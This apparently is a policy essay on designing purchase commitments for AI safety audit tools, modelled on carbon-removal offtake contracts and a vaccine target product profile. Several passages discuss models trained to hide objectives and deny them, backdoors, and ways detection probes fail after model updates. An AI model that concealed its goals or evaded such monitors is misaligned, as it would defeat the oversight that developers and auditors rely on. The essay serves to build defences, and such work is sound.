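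The start-up is most exposed before that point, because the buyer must still approve documents and could be slow or difficult. The template limits this risk by giving the buyer 30 days to object and requiring it to name the unmet conditions. But until the plant is running, the suggested cap on the buyer's liability for breaches other than non-payment is only $100,000. The cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, so a buyer that walked away could owe more.

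The clauses on shortfalls mostly protect the start-up and its lenders. If the plant removes only 50,000 tons in a year, the buyer takes and pays for its 40% share, 20,000 tons. The start-up must explain the shortfall but owes no damages. It may not sell the buyer's tons to a higher bidder, and if it does, it must replace them or hand over the proceeds. The buyer can cancel only if deliveries fall below a minimum quantity, typically a percentage of the contract's total tons that must arrive within the first two years. A start-up that expects to miss its starting date automatically gets one extension of up to six months if it explains the delay.

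Buyers have few other ways to end the contract. They can terminate if the start-up becomes insolvent, commits a serious breach that it doesn't repair, or comes under the control of an unacceptable owner, such as an oil company. Bebbington says the grounds are limited because a lender won't finance a plant if the customer can easily get out of the contract. An annex lets the lender bring in another operator if the start-up defaults on its loan.

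Frontier also left out terms that are common in renewable-energy contracts, so its suppliers don't post collateral, guarantee volumes or pay fixed sums for each late ton. Bebbington argues that a buyer loses little when carbon removal arrives late, and that heavy penalties would scare off the entrepreneurs the scheme is meant to attract. Damages apply mainly to bad faith, such as delivering invalid tons. The carbon-removal adviser Robert Höglund told Latitude Media that the terms seem designed to help suppliers grow.

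In return for signing early, the buyer gets a right of first offer. The start-up must offer the buyer a share of any surplus, and of the output of later projects, before selling to others. For new projects the start-up names the price, but if the buyer declines, the start-up can't sell to anyone else for less without returning to the buyer first. This gives buyers a chance at the cheaper tons their early money helped make possible. Frontier chose a right of first offer over a right of first refusal so that a buyer couldn't hold out indefinitely.

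The last important clause lets the parties revise the measurement protocol without reopening the price. Suppose a start-up must deduct 10% from its estimate to allow for uncertainty, and a revision raises the deduction to 20%. A batch measured at 10,000 tons now earns credits for 8,000 tons instead of 9,000. At $300 a ton, the start-up receives $2.4 million instead of $2.7 million, and must also pay for any new instruments. The revision doesn't affect tons already delivered or work already finished.

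Bebbington describes the clause as balanced because neither party can change the protocol alone. However, the start-up must accept any change that the credit issuer recommends and the buyer approves. The buyer benefits from up-to-date science, while the start-up bears most of the financial risk that new findings will be unfavorable to it.

### Tons sold and tons delivered

Seven of Frontier's suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly twice the previous year's amount. Frontier's public dashboard, *Progress*, showed total deliveries of 91,837 tons in October 2026, or 5% of the 1,835,427 contracted. Deliveries are accelerating, since 63,800 of those tons arrived after November 2025, and Frontier had forecast a little over 50,000 for all of 2026.

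Most of the tons aren't due yet, so the 5% isn't a success rate. Arbor's contract starts in 2028, as does one that Frontier announced in October 2026 with 44.01, which turns CO₂ into rock. The dashboard's headline totals don't separate late tons from tons that aren't due yet, so they don't show how many suppliers are on schedule. Frontier admits that many companies were late or fell short in 2025, and blames slow verification by registries, hardware that performed worse at larger scale, and long waits for underground storage.

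The gap between contracted and delivered tons is just as wide in the rest of the market. Gevo (2026), a US fuel company that sells removal credits, cites data from the tracking site CDR.fyi showing that suppliers have delivered about 3% of roughly 50 million contracted tons. A year earlier, Latitude Media put the figure at 2.5%. In the first quarter of 2026, according to *Carbon removal posts record Q1 in 2026*, buyers contracted 2.3 million tons and suppliers delivered 145,000.

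The buyer's choice of technology seems to explain much of the difference in speed. Alexander Rink of CDR.fyi calculates in *Durable CDR Market Update* (2026) that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier account for only 17% of contracted tons but 90% of delivered tons. These figures mainly reflect Microsoft's contracts, because Microsoft is a much larger buyer than Frontier. But Frontier also rules out the easiest option, biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste, which made up the largest share of 2025 deliveries according to *Reflecting on Progress*. Even biochar suppliers delivered 54% less than they had forecast, according to figures from Supercritical, a company that arranges carbon-removal purchases, reported in *Carbon Removal Weekly Summary* (2026).

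A funder of AI safety tools should expect a similar record. If it signs contracts for tools that need several years of work, it will have received few of them for most of that time, and critics will be able to quote a very low delivery rate. Publishing the delivery schedule at the start would help people tell a late tool from one that isn't due yet.

### Measuring the ton

Some carbon removal methods are closed systems, in which the CO₂ passes through equipment. A direct air capture plant draws air through a material that binds CO₂, then pumps the CO₂ underground through a pipe with a meter that records the amount. The supplier subtracts the emissions from building and powering the plant to get the net amount removed.

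Even for direct air capture, the amount of carbon counted as removed depends partly on accounting rules. A plant that takes electricity from the grid may cause a gas-fired power station to burn more fuel, and the rules must settle whether to count the resulting emissions. Frontier's *Approved issuers and protocols for offtake* accepts one direct air capture protocol only from suppliers who also follow Frontier's own clean energy rules.

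Carbon removal is harder to measure when suppliers bury carbon from plants. They can meter how much they put into the ground, but not how much would have stayed in a forest or field if they had left the plants alone. Frontier conceded in August 2026 that poorly designed biomass projects have raised legitimate concerns about exaggerated climate benefits and deforestation. Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* shows 1.1 million contracted tons from biomass methods, more than half of everything Frontier has bought.

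Carbon removal is hard to measure in open systems because the CO₂ doesn't pass through a pipe where it can be metered. In enhanced rock weathering, for example, a supplier spreads crushed rock on farmland. The rock reacts with CO₂ dissolved in rainwater and forms bicarbonate, which streams carry to the sea. The supplier can estimate the CO₂ removed by sampling the soil before and after to work out how much of the rock has dissolved, but the change in the soil may be small compared with the natural variation in a field.

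Suppose a year's weathering has washed out 1% of the calcium in the top layer of soil, and that samples from different spots typically differ from the average by 20%. The average of 400 samples would have a random error of about 1%, as large as the change. Reducing the error to a tenth of the change would take 40,000 samples. Suppliers can do much better by returning to the same spots and comparing calcium with elements that barely wash out, such as titanium. But soil samples can't show what happens downstream, where some of the bicarbonate may turn back into CO₂, so suppliers need a model for that part. Because nobody can sample a billion acres, Frontier expects rock weathering to rely on models even more as it grows.

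Carbon removal by ocean alkalinity enhancement is also hard to measure. A supplier adds alkaline minerals to seawater, which then absorbs more CO₂ from the air as currents spread it over a wide area. In 2025, Frontier's buyers agreed to pay the Canadian company Planetary $31.3 million to remove 115,211 tons of CO₂. Frontier (2025) noted that Planetary dissolves its minerals before releasing them, which removes uncertainty about when and where they dissolve. Planetary still has to use sensors and computer models to estimate how much CO₂ the water absorbs from the air. The contract requires it to share its data, so outside scientists can check some of this work.

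Frontier deals with these uncertainties mainly by paying for fewer tons. Applicants must discount the volume they offer, and the protocol must estimate the uncertainty and adjust the number of credits to match. These deductions work well against random error but do much less about bias. If the accepted model underestimates how much carbon escapes from rivers, every supplier that uses it will receive too many credits, and extra soil samples won't reveal the mistake.

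Revisions to a protocol can correct the bias later. Frontier's list of approved protocols gives a date of January 2025 for the rules on farmland weathering from Isometric, which issues credits, and July 2026 for version 1.2. But it isn't obvious what happens to credits a buyer has already paid for. The start-up guarantees that each credit accurately represents the carbon removed, which might entitle the buyer to a refund if better science showed that it didn't. However, a revised protocol doesn't apply to tons already delivered. If the buyer and the start-up disagreed, three arbitrators in New York would decide. Most of the public information about how this works comes from Frontier, which wants the market to grow, so independent field measurements would be better evidence that the deductions are large enough.

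### When the carbon comes back

A reversal happens when stored carbon returns to the air. Frontier avoids most of this risk by buying only long-lasting storage. Its contract defines permanent storage as at least 1,000 years, and Frontier excludes reforestation because a fire can release a forest's carbon in days. The methods that qualify include some of the hardest to measure. Frontier expects the bicarbonate from Planetary's process to stay in the ocean for more than 10,000 years, so the uncertainty is mainly about how much carbon entered the ocean.

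To address the remaining risk, the contract requires the start-up to offer the buyer replacement credits if carbon escapes because it broke the terms, for example by not following the protocol. If the buyer doesn't accept them, the start-up must refund the price. Leaks that are nobody's fault are less clearly covered, and much depends on the protocol's plan for monitoring storage and dealing with reversals, which it must include "if appropriate". The replacement duty continues after the contract ends, but the start-up may not stay in business for long after that, let alone for 1,000 years.

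Other contracts set credits aside in advance to cover leaks. One template reviewed by NREL, a US government energy laboratory, requires the seller to keep a "recourse pool" of credits for as long as the carbon is supposed to stay stored. Carbon markets usually call this a buffer pool. If suppliers that have removed 100,000 tons put a tenth of their credits into the pool and one site leaks 4,000 tons, cancelling 4,000 credits from the pool leaves the buyers no worse off. Another template has a contractor watch for reversals and gives the buyer different remedies depending on whether the supplier could have avoided them.

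A buffer pool works best when failures are independent. If many sites leak for the same reason, such as a mistaken assumption about a type of rock, the pool runs out. Insurance has the same weakness, and insurers charge more when they can't estimate the risk. Bebbington mentions policies that pay out when a supplier fails to deliver but considers them immature, and Frontier's deals went ahead without them.

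### Which clauses would suit a safety tool

Carbon removal has the advantage of a standard unit. A ton of CO₂ has the same effect on the climate whoever removes it, so buyers can add up tons from different suppliers, compare prices and deduct for uncertainty. Safety tools have no comparable unit. If a detector misses a fifth of the hidden objectives it looks for, 100 audits with it aren't worth 80 audits with a perfect one, because the missed objectives may be the most dangerous and the auditor can't tell which clean reports to believe.

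Buyers don't treat all tons of carbon removal alike, though. Frontier won't buy credits from ethanol plants that bury their CO₂, while Gevo sells those credits to other companies. Mondaq's *The Legal Framework Of Carbon Dioxide Removals* discusses whether buyers can treat a ton removed as equivalent to a ton never emitted. Frontier's contracts also average about $370 a ton, although it says it is aiming for technology that costs less than $100. It pays the difference because it wants the technology to mature, and it can count tons in the meantime. Buyers of interpretability tools could count audits in the same way, provided that nobody treats the number of audits as a measure of safety.

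A more serious difference is that safety tools, unlike soil measurements, have adversaries. A model might learn to conceal an objective from a detector, particularly if its developer trains it in a way that rewards passing the test, and an attacker will look for whatever an unlearning test missed. Carbon markets guard against suppliers who exaggerate by using methods such as independent verification and refunds for invalid deliveries. These methods would also help a buyer of safety tools, but they don't protect against an opponent who studies the test.

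| Clause | For a safety tool |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed price and volume | Carries over, with audits or treated models as the unit |
| Payment on delivery | Carries over, if the parties can agree on a test |
| Project description | Needs rewriting, since naming a technique could tie the supplier to one that becomes obsolete |
| Conditions precedent | Carries over; access to the models should be one of them |
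| Minimum quantity and proportional delivery | Suits audits; awkward for unlearning, where there may be only a few sales |
| Limited termination and no penalty for honest failure | Carries over, because the supplier is a start-up with an unproven method |
| Right of first offer | Of little use to a funder that wants every auditor to have the tool |
| Deduction for uncertainty | Doesn't carry over |
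| Replacement or refund | Carries over, but doesn't undo the harm |
| Protocol revision without a new price | Carries over only with more protection for the supplier |

The refund clause protects the buyer of a safety tool less than the buyer of a carbon credit, because the safety buyer relies on the result. An invalid carbon credit leaves some extra CO₂ in the air, and the buyer can pay someone else to remove it. If a faulty detector clears a model that has a hidden objective, the developer may release the model before anyone notices, and returning the audit fee won't help. Knowledge removed by unlearning could also return to a model within days, and a refund wouldn't fix that reversal either.

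Some clauses matter mainly to lenders, who can take over a plant if a start-up fails. A company building a detector has little to mortgage and would probably raise money from investors who accept more risk. Those investors would still want to know that the buyer can't easily back out, so the limits on termination are worth keeping even if the detailed provisions for lenders are not.

The protocol-revision clause is the hardest to adapt to AI safety tools. When a carbon protocol changes, a supplier typically loses only part of its revenue, because its process still removes carbon. When someone discovers a new way to hide an objective from a detector, the detector may fail the revised test completely, after its developer has spent years building it to pass the old one. A buyer that never revised its test would pay for obsolete tools, but few start-ups would invest if a revision could reduce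 their payment to zero. Frontier's exemption for completed work would cover audits a supplier had already carried out. The supplier would also need either time to keep selling under the old test or a payment towards adapting the tool.

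## Writing a product specification that survives new AI models

The vaccine donors and Frontier both had to describe a product before anyone had made it. Frontier uses a measurement protocol that the parties can revise. The vaccine donors used a target product profile, which states the minimum and preferred properties a future product must have. The profile is the better starting point for an audit tool because such a tool, like a vaccine, has to meet several requirements at once. But AI developers replace their models every few months, while pneumococcus changes slowly.

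### What a target product profile contains

The World Health Organization (WHO) writes profiles for vaccines, medicines, diagnostic tests and medical devices. According to WHO's *Target Product Profiles, preferred product characteristics and target regimen profiles*, these profiles help developers and funders agree on what to aim for. A product that falls below a profile's minimum value isn't usable, and the preferred value describes what WHO would like to see.

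WHO's *Target Product Profile for the Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines* (November 2007) calls its requirements the "minimally acceptable standard" for support from the fund. The minimum values below are WHO's, and the preferred values come from the December 2008 supplement on Gavi's website.

| Property | Minimum | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strains covered | Types that cause at least 60% of invasive disease in the target region, including types 1, 5 and 14 | Wider coverage, with attention to drug-resistant strains |
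| Doses | No more than three in the first year of life, starting by six weeks of age | A schedule with fewer doses in early infancy |
| Storage | Stable for 24 months at 2–8 °C | A longer shelf life, ideally without refrigeration |
| Safety | Comparable to the vaccine already on the market, or better | Safety studies in malnourished and low-birth-weight infants |

Gavi's supplement explains the 60% minimum. Covering 60% of disease takes four to seven strain types in each region. Covering 80% would take two to eight more in most regions and 14 more in Asia, and each addition makes the vaccine harder to produce, so fewer manufacturers could compete. The 60% minimum is also consistent with the evidence that such a vaccine was worth buying. In a trial in The Gambia, a vaccine halved invasive pneumococcal disease and cut child deaths by 16%. Vaccines of this kind prevent about 88% of the disease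 caused by the strains they contain, so halving all invasive disease requires coverage of about 57% (0.50 ÷ 0.88), which is below the 60% minimum.

The designers could therefore calculate the contract's minimum requirement from the number of lives they wanted to save. Buyers can't do this yet for an audit tool, because nobody has measured how much more harm an audit prevents if it finds 70% of hidden objectives rather than 50%. The buyer will have to set the minimum by expert judgement, and suppliers will probably dispute it.

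When the candidates in a priority area are still in early development, WHO writes "preferred product characteristics" instead of a target product profile. These state its preferences and set no minimum. The pneumococcal profile could set a minimum with more confidence because the vaccines were close to completion. Interpretability tools look more like the early-stage candidates. A purchase commitment needs a minimum so that the buyer can refuse a bad product. A buyer who can't yet defend a minimum should probably publish its preferences, fund some grants and wait.

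A diagnostic test resembles an audit tool more than a vaccine does, because the test and the tool both report a finding that someone else has to act on. WHO's *Target product profile* for diagnostics in low- and middle-income countries is a generic document that WHO staff use to draft profiles for particular diseases. A buyer of audit tools could similarly write a stable main profile and a short annex for each family of models. A new model would then normally require a new annex but no other change to the contract.

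### Function or method

A specification can describe a tool's function, such as "finds a planted objective," or its method, such as "uses sparse autoencoders."

A purely functional specification lets a supplier build for the test. If the testers plant objectives by training models on invented documents, a supplier might produce a detector that recognises the traces of this training, whatever the documents were about. The detector would pass the test but be useless for finding an objective that a model acquired by accident from a badly designed reward.

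Even an honest supplier's score depends heavily on how the testers plant the objectives. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit it when asked. They found that models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and that better training against confession made audits harder.

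The requirement "finds 70% of planted objectives" has no fixed meaning, because a tool's score depends on which objectives are in the test. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the easy objectives and 20% of the hard ones. It scores 76% and qualifies if the test contains 80 models with easy objectives and 20 with hard ones, but it scores 55% and fails if there are 50 of each. The specification has to set a minimum score for each way of planting an objective, or at least fix the mixture of methods in the test.

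A specification that names a method can commit the buyer to the wrong tools. If a buyer had promised in 2024 to pay for tools based on sparse autoencoders, it would have tied its suppliers to a technique that, as Delaney notes, has since lost favour. It would have had to pay for an autoencoder that found nothing. The contract would also have excluded the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues found most effective in their tests, which used a second AI model to write varied prompts for the model under audit.

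A specification can also favor one method through its test. The pneumococcal profile didn't require any particular technology, but its main laboratory test measured antibodies against the bacterium's sugar coating, which the leading vaccines targeted. Some developers were working on vaccines made from the bacterium's proteins. Gavi kept these eligible in principle but left their criteria until the candidates were further along. A supplier of an unconventional audit tool would be similarly unsure how the tool would be judged if, for example, the buyer's test only worked on tools that produce a list of readable features.

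A buyer usually has a reason for preferring a method, and it can often write a requirement based on that reason instead of naming the method. If it wants a tool that reads a model's internals because a model might lie about its goals, it can require the tool to work on models that have learned to deny their goals. A tool that succeeds by questioning the model would then qualify. If that would disappoint the buyer, its aim is to advance interpretability as a science, and a grant would do that better.

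### A draft profile for the audit tool

The profile below is design reasoning, and its numbers are only illustrative. A real buyer would need to test them against what current tools can do.

| Property | Minimum | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model | Runs inside the developer's own systems, with full access to the model's parameters and internal activity | Needs internal activity from only a few parts of the model |
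| Models covered | Three families from different developers, at least one of which reasons in writing before it answers | Any language model, including designs that appear after signing |
| Detection | Finds 70% of planted objectives, and at least 50% for each way of planting them | Finds 90%, and at least 80% for each way |
| False alarms | Reports an objective in at most 5% of clean models | At most 1% |
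| Expert time | 40 hours per audit | 8 hours |
| Computing cost | $20,000 per audit | $2,000 |
| Adaptation | Meets all the other minimums on a new version of a covered model within 30 days of access | Within 7 days |
| Disclosure | The certifier, who signs off delivery, receives the full method and all known failures | The supplier also publishes the method, after a delay |

The tool should have to meet all these minimums in the same test runs. Otherwise a supplier could reach the detection rate by spending 400 expert hours on each model, then meet the 40-hour limit in a separate, hastier audit. The limits on time and computing cost matter because they determine how many models a small auditing firm can examine in a year.

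Gavi's supplement requires every property to be unequivocal and measurable by the developers themselves. Suppliers of the audit tool therefore need practice models with planted objectives, so they can tell whether they are close before they ask for the official test. The official test must use different models, because suppliers will tune their tools to the practice set. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, so these would work well for practice but poorly for the official test.

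If the supplier publishes everything about its tool, other researchers can find mistakes in it, but a developer could also train a model to evade it. Delaying publication protects the tool while auditors are relying on it most, and the public still gets the method eventually. The delay also benefits the supplier by keeping rivals from copying the tool immediately.

The line on adaptation is the most unusual and has no counterpart in the vaccine profile. How strict it should be depends on how often models change and how much worse the tools perform when they do.

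### How often the target changes

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* from the news site The Decoder.

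These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model stays in use after a rival overtakes it, and an auditor may care more about one developer's models than about the leading model. Release dates are more useful. According to Epoch AI's table, Anthropic released six versions of its Claude Opus model between May 2025 and May 2026, or one every ten or eleven weeks. With the 30-day limit in the draft profile, an auditor would have a working tool for about six weeks before the next version arrived. If that pace continued, a five-year commitment would span about 25 versions of a single product line.

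Some releases are the same model with more training, while others may have a new design. A specification that treated all releases alike would either require testing far too often or leave important changes untested.

### Which tools survive a new model

Most of the evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to produce a score, such as how harmful a request looks. A probe does much less than a full audit tool, but an audit tool may contain many probes, and they are easy to test.

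Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each alarm threshold so that it would flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with its successor and left the probes and thresholds unchanged. They made 18 such comparisons with public models. The first nine mostly tested updates that turned a raw model into one that follows instructions. False alarms at least doubled in eight of these, and rose from 1% to 15% in the worst case. The other nine were mostly between versions of models that already followed instructions. False alarms at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one.

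The probes could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, never changed by more than 0.006 in the comparisons where false alarms doubled or halved. The new model had shifted all the scores up or down, so the old threshold was now in the wrong place.

A specification that sets a minimum AUROC would have accepted all 18 probes, including those whose alarms had become useless. The contract should instead set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, both measured at a threshold the supplier has fixed beforehand. Shire and Kim also tried a simple check that runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the new false-alarm rate from the scores. In their first group of updates, it caught 92% of the damaged probes and correctly cleared 90%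 of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of the damaged ones.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can do more lasting damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on two small open models after 12 kinds of update. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases and left about one probe in seven unusable. The damage also depended on the probe's subject, with large losses in 57% of cases for probes for private information and 8% for probes that predict whether a model will refuse a request.

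Duan's results on repair are more encouraging. New probes trained on the updated model recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. Translating the new model's activity back into the old model's terms also worked and needed no new labelled examples. It repaired all 111 damaged cases in a smaller follow-up test. Shire and Kim are less positive about this kind of repair because it often left the false-alarm rate well off target.

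Other researchers are trying to build portable probes from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, after a small Qwen model was fine-tuned. One portable design did better on that model but worse on a larger one from the same family, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a design that is portable on one model will be portable on the next.

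A tool made for an ordinary model may still work on a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes from four raw models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own instruction-following version, and the other had learned to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos judged the probes reusable on both, but Shire and Kim point out that he relied on a measure of ranking, and that at their default threshold the probes raised more false alarms on the models that imitate R1. The most likely failure is therefore again a misplaced threshold. An audit tool that reads a model's written reasoning has a different risk, because a later model might write less of it or write it less candidly.

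Sparse autoencoders also carry over fairly well within a model family. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders trained on a raw Gemma model with versions trained further on chat conversations. Both reconstructed the chat model's activity about equally well, but the chat-trained ones better captured the pattern that makes the model refuse a request. Their similarity to the true pattern was 0.98, against 0.86 for the others (1 would be a perfect match). That difference matters more to a safety auditor than average reconstruction quality. Researchers already reuse autoencoders in this way. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained one on the raw version of GPT-4o, then used it on versions with further training.

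There is less evidence about moving safety tools between models of different sizes and designs. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. The vector came from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and suppressed a backdoor. With a small translating network, it also worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The backdoor's response to its trigger fell from nearly every time to less than 5% of the time. The paper concludes that safety methods transfer reliably to much larger models. It also cites work in which a small model's outputs helped to train GPT-4, and a comparison of how models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent words. But the evidence for moving interpretability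 tools to frontier models is thin, because the largest model that received a transferred steering vector had 8 billion parameters, and suppressing a known backdoor is easier than finding an unknown one.

The buyer would be paying for a complete audit tool that carries over from one frontier model to the next, and none of these studies tested that. They suggest that a tool made for one version often needs a small repair for the next, and occasionally a large one. They offer little guidance on what happens when a developer changes the design of its models.

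### Rules for dealing with turnover

The buyer can choose a fixed reference model, such as a particular open model that anyone can download, and pay for any tool that passes on it. This is the easiest rule for the supplier, which can test its tool every day against a target that never changes. The drawback for the buyer is that the reference model goes out of date. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That gap is tolerable at signing, but if the research then takes three years, the tool will qualify on a model more than three years old.

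Updating the reference model would reduce the delay. Upadhyay and colleagues propose that the law require each frontier developer to release an imitation of every major model, with 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, within three months. They estimate that an imitation with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. If developers did this, the buyer could use a current family of reference models. Without such a law, the buyer would have to persuade developers to release the imitations. Even then, it wouldn't know whether a tool that works on an imitation also works on the original.

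A stricter rule is to test the tool on models that come out after the supplier has delivered it. The supplier can't tune its tool to a model it hasn't seen, so a pass is good evidence that the tool generalises. But the supplier waits months for its money and may lose it because a developer changed a model's design. The buyer has to prepare new test models each time, get access from developers, and pay a higher price because the supplier bears a risk it can't control.

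Under payment per model generation, the supplier collects part of the price when its tool first qualifies and another part each time the tool qualifies on a new generation. This gives the supplier a reason to keep a maintenance team, and the buyer never pays for coverage it doesn't receive. The drawbacks are that testing must be repeated and the supplier's income is less certain, which will make it harder to raise money for the original research. The contract must also define a generation. Version names are a poor guide because developers choose them for marketing reasons. Duan's results suggest that any further training of the model would be a better trigger for retesting. The supplier would then run a cheap check like Shire and Kim's on every update, and the certifier would repeat the full test only if the check failed or the developer announced a new design.

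An independent panel could also review the specification on a schedule, perhaps once a year. The pneumococcal commitment had such a panel, but it could only make the requirements less demanding. WHO's *Target Product Profiles for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) records a small change of this kind, in which WHO dropped a requirement for barcodes on outer packaging weeks after publishing a revised profile. A rule that allows only loosening is ideal for suppliers because it prevents another form of hold-up, in which the buyer raises the requirements after suppliers have spent their money.

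The specification for an audit tool also needs tightening, since models may acquire new ways of hiding an objective. The designers of the vaccine commitment faced a milder version of this problem. When a vaccine suppresses the strains it contains, other strains can take their place. Gavi's supplement mentions a Finnish trial in which vaccinated children had 33% more ear infections from strains outside the vaccine. The designers still judged eligibility by 2008 strain data for the whole life of the scheme. They planned to update the data, but only to help countries forecast demand and choose among the eligible vaccines. Since the fund paid only when a country requested a vaccine, an outdated vaccine could stay eligible but lose its customers.

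The same division could work for audit tools. A frozen test would decide whether a tool is eligible for payment, and a current test, with public results, would help auditors choose among eligible tools. The supplier would know what it must achieve, and it would still lose sales if its tool became obsolete. This depends on auditors having a real choice and wanting the better tool. If there is only one supplier, or if the auditors' clients prefer a tool that rarely finds anything, the current test won't have much effect. In that case the panel should be able to tighten the requirements, but only for later generations and with perhaps six months' notice, so that payments the supplier has already earned are safe. Frontier's protocol clause protects completed work similarly. The buyer pays for the panel, and the supplier has to price in the chance of a harder test.

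Finally, the commitment can have an end date, so that the buyer doesn't lock up money for a kind of tool the field has abandoned and can write a new specification. But a supplier that finishes a month late gets nothing, and fewer suppliers will start as the date approaches. The buyer could soften the deadline by giving an extension to suppliers that have already passed an intermediate test. Any commitment needs an end date, but it doesn't keep a tool current in the meantime.

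### One tool, two contracts

Shire and Kim's data can show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose one of their probes is the product, and the contract requires it to catch at least 70% of harmful prompts while flagging at most 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also, using invented dollar figures, that the supplier spends $1.2 million on development and the buyer offers $2 million in total.

On version 0.1 of the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe catches 73.8% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so it qualifies. On version 0.2, with the probe and threshold unchanged, it catches only 36.5%, and false alarms fall to about a twentieth of their former rate. This failure is especially bad because the user sees fewer alarms and may conclude that the new model receives fewer dangerous requests.

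Under a fixed reference model, only the tool's results on version 0.1 count. The supplier collects $2 million, makes a profit of $800,000 and has met its obligations. The buyer has a tool that misses nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts on the version people now use, and has no right to a repair.

Suppose the contract pays per generation, with $1 million for version 0.1 and $500,000 for each of the next two versions on which the tool qualifies within 60 days. The supplier then has a strong reason to find out what went wrong. The probe's AUROC has barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973, so the supplier can choose a new threshold by running stored harmless prompts through version 0.2. Shire and Kim found that this brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in their first group. Here it would probably also recover most of the lost detection, though a nearly unchanged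 AUROC doesn't guarantee it. If the work costs $20,000, the supplier nets $480,000 from the second version and the buyer has a tool that works on it.

Under the same contract, a probe would also fail if it raised too many false alarms on a new model. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, its detection rate rose from 77% to 84%, but its false alarm rate more than doubled, to over 2%. That probe would fail the test until the supplier raised its threshold.

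But the supplier doesn't know in advance whether each repair will be cheap. Suppose each time there is an 80% chance that the repair costs $20,000 and a 20% chance that the tool stops working for good. After subtracting the repair cost, the expected income from the second version is $384,000. From the third it is about $307,000, since both repairs have to succeed. The supplier's expected profit is then about $490,000, compared with a certain $800,000 under the fixed reference model. If the chance of a cheap repair falls below about 32%, the supplier expects to lose money and doesn't start.

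The better rule therefore depends on how fragile the tool is. Duan's repairs suggest that, when a developer only trains an existing model further, the chance of a cheap fix is high enough for payment per generation. For a new design, nobody has a good estimate of that chance. A buyer could instead pay $1.2 million for the first version, enough to cover the whole development cost, and $400,000 for each of the next two. The total is the same, and the supplier at least breaks even if the tool qualifies once, but the buyer may pay $1.2 million for a tool that lasts a single generation.

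## How a buyer could verify an interpretability tool

Shire and Kim could grade their probes because they knew which prompts were harmful. A buyer of an audit tool has no comparable list of flaws for a real model. The buyer has to try the tool on models with flaws the testers already know, then judge how well the results apply to models whose flaws are unknown.

The buyer also has to settle what the seller is promising, because "audited interpretability" could mean at least three things. If the tool reports that a model has learned to flatter whoever grades it, the seller might be claiming that this report is faithful, meaning that it describes something that drives the model's answers. The seller might instead be claiming that auditors find more hidden objectives with the tool than without it. The boldest claim is that the tool would catch an objective that arose by accident.

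| Claim | Test it needs | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation is faithful | Change the part of the model that the explanation names and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted | Whether the explanation is any use to an auditor |
| The tool helps an auditor | Give the same models to auditors with and without the tool | Whether the gain extends to objectives unlike the planted ones |
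| The tool finds problems nobody planted | Record its findings on ordinary models, then check them by other means | How many problems it missed |

The buyer cares most about problems nobody planted, but the benefit to auditors is much easier to measure.

### Is the explanation true of the model?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose judging interpretability claims on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. Their causal tests are the easiest to put in a contract. The necessity score is

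1 − (strength of the behaviour with the named parts disabled ÷ strength with them intact)

If a model flatters its grader in 80% of answers, but in only 20% after the tester disables the features the tool named, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. For the sufficiency score, the tester disables everything else and measures how much flattery remains. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests with randomly chosen parts of the same size, since damage to almost any part of a model may change its behaviour a little. They also check whether unrelated behaviours change.

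Such tests check one explanation at a time, whereas benchmarks score a whole method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, compares methods for finding which parts of a model perform a task and methods for finding where it represents a particular variable. Testers score the second kind by altering the variable where the method located it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The best method of the second kind was one that researchers had trained to look for the variable in question. The features found by sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw neurons.

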